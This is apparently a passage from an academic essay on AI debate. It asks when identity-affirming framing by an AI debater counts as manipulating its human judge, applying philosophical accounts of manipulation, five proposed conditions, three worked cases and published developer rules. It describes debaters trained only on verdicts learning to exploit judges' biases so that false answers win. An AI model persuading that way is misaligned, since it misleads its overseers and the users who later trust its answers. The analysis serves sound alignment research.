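Much of this disagreement depends on whether a frame removes a distortion or introduces one. Suppose a debater argues that the water table is falling, and the judge's fear of regulation divides the odds the judge gives that claim by 4. If the evidence favours the claim by 3 to 1, the fear lowers the odds to 3 to 4 and the judge gives the wrong verdict. A sentence that removes the fear, and does nothing else, restores the odds to 3 to 1. If the evidence is instead 3 to 1 against the claim, the fear lowers the odds to 1 to 12, and the same sentence restores them only to 1 to 3, so the debater still loses. Such a sentence can win a debate only when the evidence supports the debater.

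If a judge has no such fear, and a frame multiplies the odds by 4 because it is pleasant to agree with, then evidence that puts the odds at 3 to 1 against the fall leaves the judge at 4 to 3 in favour. The debater wins with a false answer.

Kahan's defence covers the first use and not the second. The same sentence about water markets could do either, depending on how strong the judge's fear is, which a debater can't see. If the fear only halves the odds and the sentence multiplies them by 4, the odds end up twice what they should be, a bias as large as the original but in the opposite direction. The geoengineering experiment can't show which happened to its readers, because nobody knows how they would have rated the study without any bias.

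### What theories of manipulation imply

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Identity framing doesn't literally bypass reason, as subliminal advertisements are popularly thought to do, because the judge has to read the remark about water markets and grasp what it implies. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. If Kahan is right that people mostly register identity cues unconsciously, a frame can be a hidden influence even though the judge can see the words. An opponent who points out the frame makes the judge aware of the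 sentence, but perhaps not of the effect it has already had.

An AI debater's openness about wanting to win is not a full defence against the charge of manipulation. Some philosophers hold that manipulators hide their intentions. On that view the debater would mostly be cleared, because the judge knows it is trying to win. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and nagging still seems manipulative.

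Massimo Renzo's account is more demanding. He argues that manipulators use people's own reasoning to stop them from responding properly to their reasons for action. This includes getting people to do the right thing for the wrong reason. If the idea extends from action to belief, a debater that wins a true verdict by appealing to property rights has still manipulated the judge. But a sentence that removes a fear would not count as manipulation, because it helps the judge respond to the readings.

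Trickery accounts of manipulation treat deception as one special case. Robert Noggle's 1996 version holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. Attention also falls short of its ideal when someone dwells on what matters little to the choice. A true sentence that shifts the judge's attention from forty wells to water markets fits this description. For Claudia Mills, a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. A debater could reply that it only mentioned water markets in passing, not as a reason to believe the readings. This is a weak excuse if the debater included the remark because judges treat it as a reason.

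Under Keith Dowding's ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy, persuaders may appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share. A debater that praises self-reliance to one judge and solidarity to the next would violate these conditions. It's not clear that an AI system could ever meet the condition about emotions.

In Mills's version, the manipulator knows that the reasons are bad, which is hard to apply to a system that has only learned from verdicts that mentioning property wins debates. *Interpersonal Manipulation* credits the trickery account with explaining many typical cases but argues that it fails at the crucial point. Michael Klenk's alternative suits AI debaters better, because it describes manipulation as negligent influence, in which someone uses a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons to the person influenced. Training that rewards only the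 verdict builds in this indifference, so a debater could manipulate in Klenk's sense without knowing anything about the judge's psychology.

Identity-affirming framing is easier to defend under the accounts based on pressure. A standard example of such pressure is a patient who takes a drug because the doctor would be upset by a refusal. A debater would apply similar pressure by warning the judge that fellow ranchers would feel contempt for them. An affirming frame does roughly the opposite by suggesting that people like the judge can accept the readings without losing their standing in the group. Stigmatising the opponent's answer, as the uncongenial Zika stories did with a health risk, comes much closer to pressure. But most of these philosophers say only that pressure is one form of manipulation, so a frame that applies none could still be manipulative in another way.

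Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" (2025) tries to unite trickery and pressure as ways of getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, and pressure leads people to choose against their better judgement. A judge who privately thinks the readings are sound but votes against them out of loyalty makes the mistake associated with pressure. On Noggle's account, a frame that prevents this mistake is not manipulative, but a frame that makes the judge overrate the readings is.

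Manipulation might also be acceptable in some settings. Marcia Baron defends a presumption against it that circumstances can defeat or outweigh. The presumption seems not to apply at all to misdirection in games, such as a footballer's feint, because the opposing player has agreed to the risk of being deceived. AI debate is formally a game, but its judge is more like the referee, whom players have no licence to fool. Preventing a great harm could outweigh the presumption, but honest means would still be better, and a debater often has them. In the trial of AI persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues, adding facts worked better than appealing to moral values.

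Shlomo Cohen rejects the presumption altogether. Cohen counts many harmless acts as manipulation, such as putting an insecure person at ease so that a conversation goes smoothly, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. Acknowledging the judge's values before giving the evidence can be close to this kind of ordinary courtesy. But a trained debater would acknowledge those values only when doing so won votes, while courtesy would be appropriate with any judge.

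### Five conditions

Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompts the charge and asking whether it is a problem. Five conditions cover the features at issue here. An identity frame might be legitimate if it is true, is relevant to the question, would still work if the debater disclosed its purpose, would not help a false answer just as much, and does not repel judges with other identities.

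An honest debater must make sure that both its words and the impression its framing creates are true. A debater that mentions only the attractive features of a remedy may mislead without saying anything false.

If only evidence bears on the question, the second condition rules out identity-affirming framing entirely, because such framing by definition leaves the evidence unchanged. A looser version would let a debater respond to an irrelevant consideration that has already come up, for instance because the opponent raised it or the judge asked about it.

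To apply the disclosure condition, we can imagine the debater adding, "I mention this because I think you dislike regulation." Many frames would look foolish next to that sentence. But people can't always undo an influence they know about, so a frame might still persuade the judge after disclosure merely because it is strong. A more revealing test is whether the judge, knowing the debater's purpose, would still be glad to have read the remark.

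The condition about false answers matters most for debate and is the easiest to make too strict. Clear prose and corrected misunderstandings also help whichever side uses them, so the condition should exclude only remarks that let a false answer win against the evidence, as the fourfold frame did in the example above.

The last condition protects judges whose values differ from the target's, in keeping with Kahan's view that every group should be offered something congenial. It is in tension with his experiment, in which the gap between groups narrowed partly because the geoengineering story put off egalitarian communitarians. The condition also can't apply to the evidence itself, since some true findings will annoy somebody. And it isn't enough alone, because a compliment that pleases everyone doesn't help judges find the truth.

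### Three cases

The table applies the conditions to three frames.

| Condition | Mentioning geoengineering in a debate on carbon dioxide | Correcting a false belief about policy | Inventing a patriotic meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes, if it includes the costs and doubts | Yes | No |
| Bears on the question | Only as a reply | Only as a reply | No |
| Survives disclosure | Unknown | Probably | Probably not |
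| Gives no equal help to a false answer | No | Yes, if it only removes a fear | No |
| Does not repel other judges | No, unless it mentions other remedies | Mostly | No |

In the first case, the debate is about how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, and the judge is a hierarchical individualist. The debater arguing for a long stay adds that scientists are therefore studying ways to remove the gas. This is true and need not mislead if the debater includes the drawbacks that Skuce found missing from the story in the original experiment. But whether people can remove the gas has no bearing on how long it stays there if they don't. This judge would welcome the remark just as much if the debater's figures were wrong, and the experiment suggests that it would put off an egalitarian communitarian.

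Mentioning geoengineering is much easier to justify as a reply than as an unprompted opening remark. If the opponent has already said that accepting that the gas stays in the atmosphere for a long time means accepting harsh limits on industry, the debater may reply that people have proposed several responses, including emission limits and removal, and that none of them affects the measurement. This reply answers a point the opponent raised, includes responses that may appeal to each kind of judge, and returns to the evidence.

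The second case is the most defensible. Suppose the judge asks whether a finding of falling groundwater would automatically shut down the farmers' pumps, and the law leaves that decision to a vote of the farmers. The debater may say so and give its reason for saying it: "I'm telling you this so that worry about the pumps doesn't affect how you judge the evidence from the wells." The statement works just as well when the debater discloses its purpose. It may also reduce the bias of an egalitarian communitarian who was eager to believe in the shortage because they hoped for restrictions.

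Two problems remain even here. A debater that corrects the mistake before anyone has made it may create the worry it means to remove. More seriously, the feared implication is sometimes real. If the finding would lead officials to shut down the pumps, an honest debater can't offer reassurance and can only say that the water level doesn't depend on what officials will do about it. A dishonest opponent in the same position could invent reassurance, so true answers with unwelcome consequences remain at a disadvantage that none of the five conditions removes.

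In the third case, the question is whether a battery keeps 80% of its capacity after 1,000 charges. The debater writes that to believe in this battery is to stand by American workers. That is false, because doubting a capacity figure doesn't betray the workers, even if Americans made the battery. The appeal has no bearing on the chemistry, would work as well for a bad battery as for a good one, and would sound absurd if the debater explained why it was there. Judges who dislike nationalist appeals may turn against the battery for equally poor reasons. Kahan's defence doesn't apply, because there was no hostile meaning to remove. If the factory had an unusually good record of honest testing, the debater could cite that record as evidence without appealing to national identity.

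### What AI developers tell their models

Two leading developers have published rules that bear on this kind of persuasion. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. To change people's beliefs, Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations, make well-reasoned arguments, and appeal to emotions or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant". It should never use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also considers it deception for Claude to create a false impression through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication.

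These rules closely match the first two conditions. An unprompted remark about water markets may be accurate, but it isn't relevant to the wells, and if it persuades through identity-protective cognition, it exploits a bias. The rules don't forbid framing as such. In one of Anthropic's examples, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that grief reflects how much they cared. The owner's feelings are part of what that conversation is about, unlike the judge's feelings about regulation in the debate over groundwater.

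Anthropic also urges caution because Claude talks with so many people that its way of responding is more like a policy than a single choice, and nudging them all could affect society more than one person doing the same. This reason applies strongly to debaters, since a trained debater applies the same habits in every debate, including those where it has the false answer. The designer therefore has to judge a frame as a rule for all debates, even if it looks harmless in one (see the table of verdicts).

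OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised it around five values in October 2026. Two of them matter most here. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of honesty and transparency requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. Human agency requires it to leave people better able to understand things and to make and act on their own choices.

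The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. The model may raise overlooked considerations and help the person reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A debater does something very similar if it thinks, "This judge would accept the readings if not for the fear of regulation, so I'll make the readings sound like good news." OpenAI's approach would favour raising the fear openly and letting the judge deal with it.

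Anthropic's rule concerns the means of persuasion, while OpenAI's value of human agency concerns what people are able to do afterwards. They lead to the same conclusions in all three cases. Both favour correcting the false belief about policy and count against the invented patriotism. Geoengineering is difficult under both because neither principle specifies how relevant a congenial implication must be, and a model could reasonably argue that hearing about more than one possible consequence of a finding strengthens the judge's agency. Geoengineering would be one of the hard cases that, Mowshowitz complains, the Model Spec does little to help with because many of its new examples have obvious answers.

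An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also commits the company not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines have not changed. They seem meant for far graver abuses than a sentence in a debate. Published rules also describe intended behaviour, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

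### A debater assigned a side

So far the debater has believed its answer, but most AI debate designs assign the sides, so one debater has to argue for something false. Rules written for conversations with users may not seem to apply here. Anthropic says its honesty norms cover sincere assertions but not performative ones, which speaker and listener both know do not directly express the speaker's own views. Claude does not lie when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request. By the same reasoning, a debater assigned the answer that the water table has held steady does not lie by arguing for it, as long as the judge knows how debates work.

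It is less clear that this exemption covers identity frames, because the reason for it doesn't apply to them. Readers who know that an essay is deliberately one-sided can discount its claims. Judges who know that a debater was assigned its side can do the same, but they may not think to discount their own pleasure at hearing farmers praised. The person who requests an essay has also chosen the exercise, whereas in a debate the designer requests the argument and the judge is the person it influences. A literal reader could still conclude that performative speech is exempt from the rule against manipulation, since Anthropic lists avoiding manipulation among the components of honesty. Only Claude's broader principles about avoiding harm would then apply.

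A designer could tell judges beforehand that debaters may appeal to their values, and ask for their consent. This would be fairer to the judges, but it would not make their verdicts more reliable. People who later rely on a system trained on those verdicts would be harmed by the errors without having consented to the tactic.

Courts handle a similar problem by separating an advocate's sincerity from the advocate's methods. A lawyer may defend a client whose story seems doubtful, but may not mislead the judge. The same separation suits debate, and the five conditions have the advantage of applying to the sentence, not to the speaker's beliefs. A debater defending the false answer can meet them when it corrects a judge's mistaken fear, and the correction does no damage because it returns the judge to the evidence. Dowding's rule against giving reasons the persuader doesn't accept would be useless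 here, since it would forbid almost everything a debater on the false side could say.

Rules about users also matter because a debater may later have some. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, a user can take the trained system's opening answer without holding a debate. A system that learned to frame evidence to affirm judges' identities might do the same for that user, who would take its answer as sincere and hear no opponent. The rules also don't obviously lapse during training. Mowshowitz quotes a new instruction in the Model Spec that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in a training run or an evaluation, unless told otherwise. If hearing many framed arguments made human judges more likely to sort facts by political side, that would be a real side effect.

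Research is a partial exception. Anthropic says that creating deceptive scenarios for legitimate AI safety testing might be acceptable. An experiment on identity framing would need a debater that deliberately adds irrelevant sentences about values, as often for false answers as for true ones. Telling the judges in advance which sentence was the frame would spoil the test. The researchers could still get the judges' general consent to misleading arguments, choose questions on which a wrong belief would do no harm, and afterwards show each judge the frame and the correct answer.
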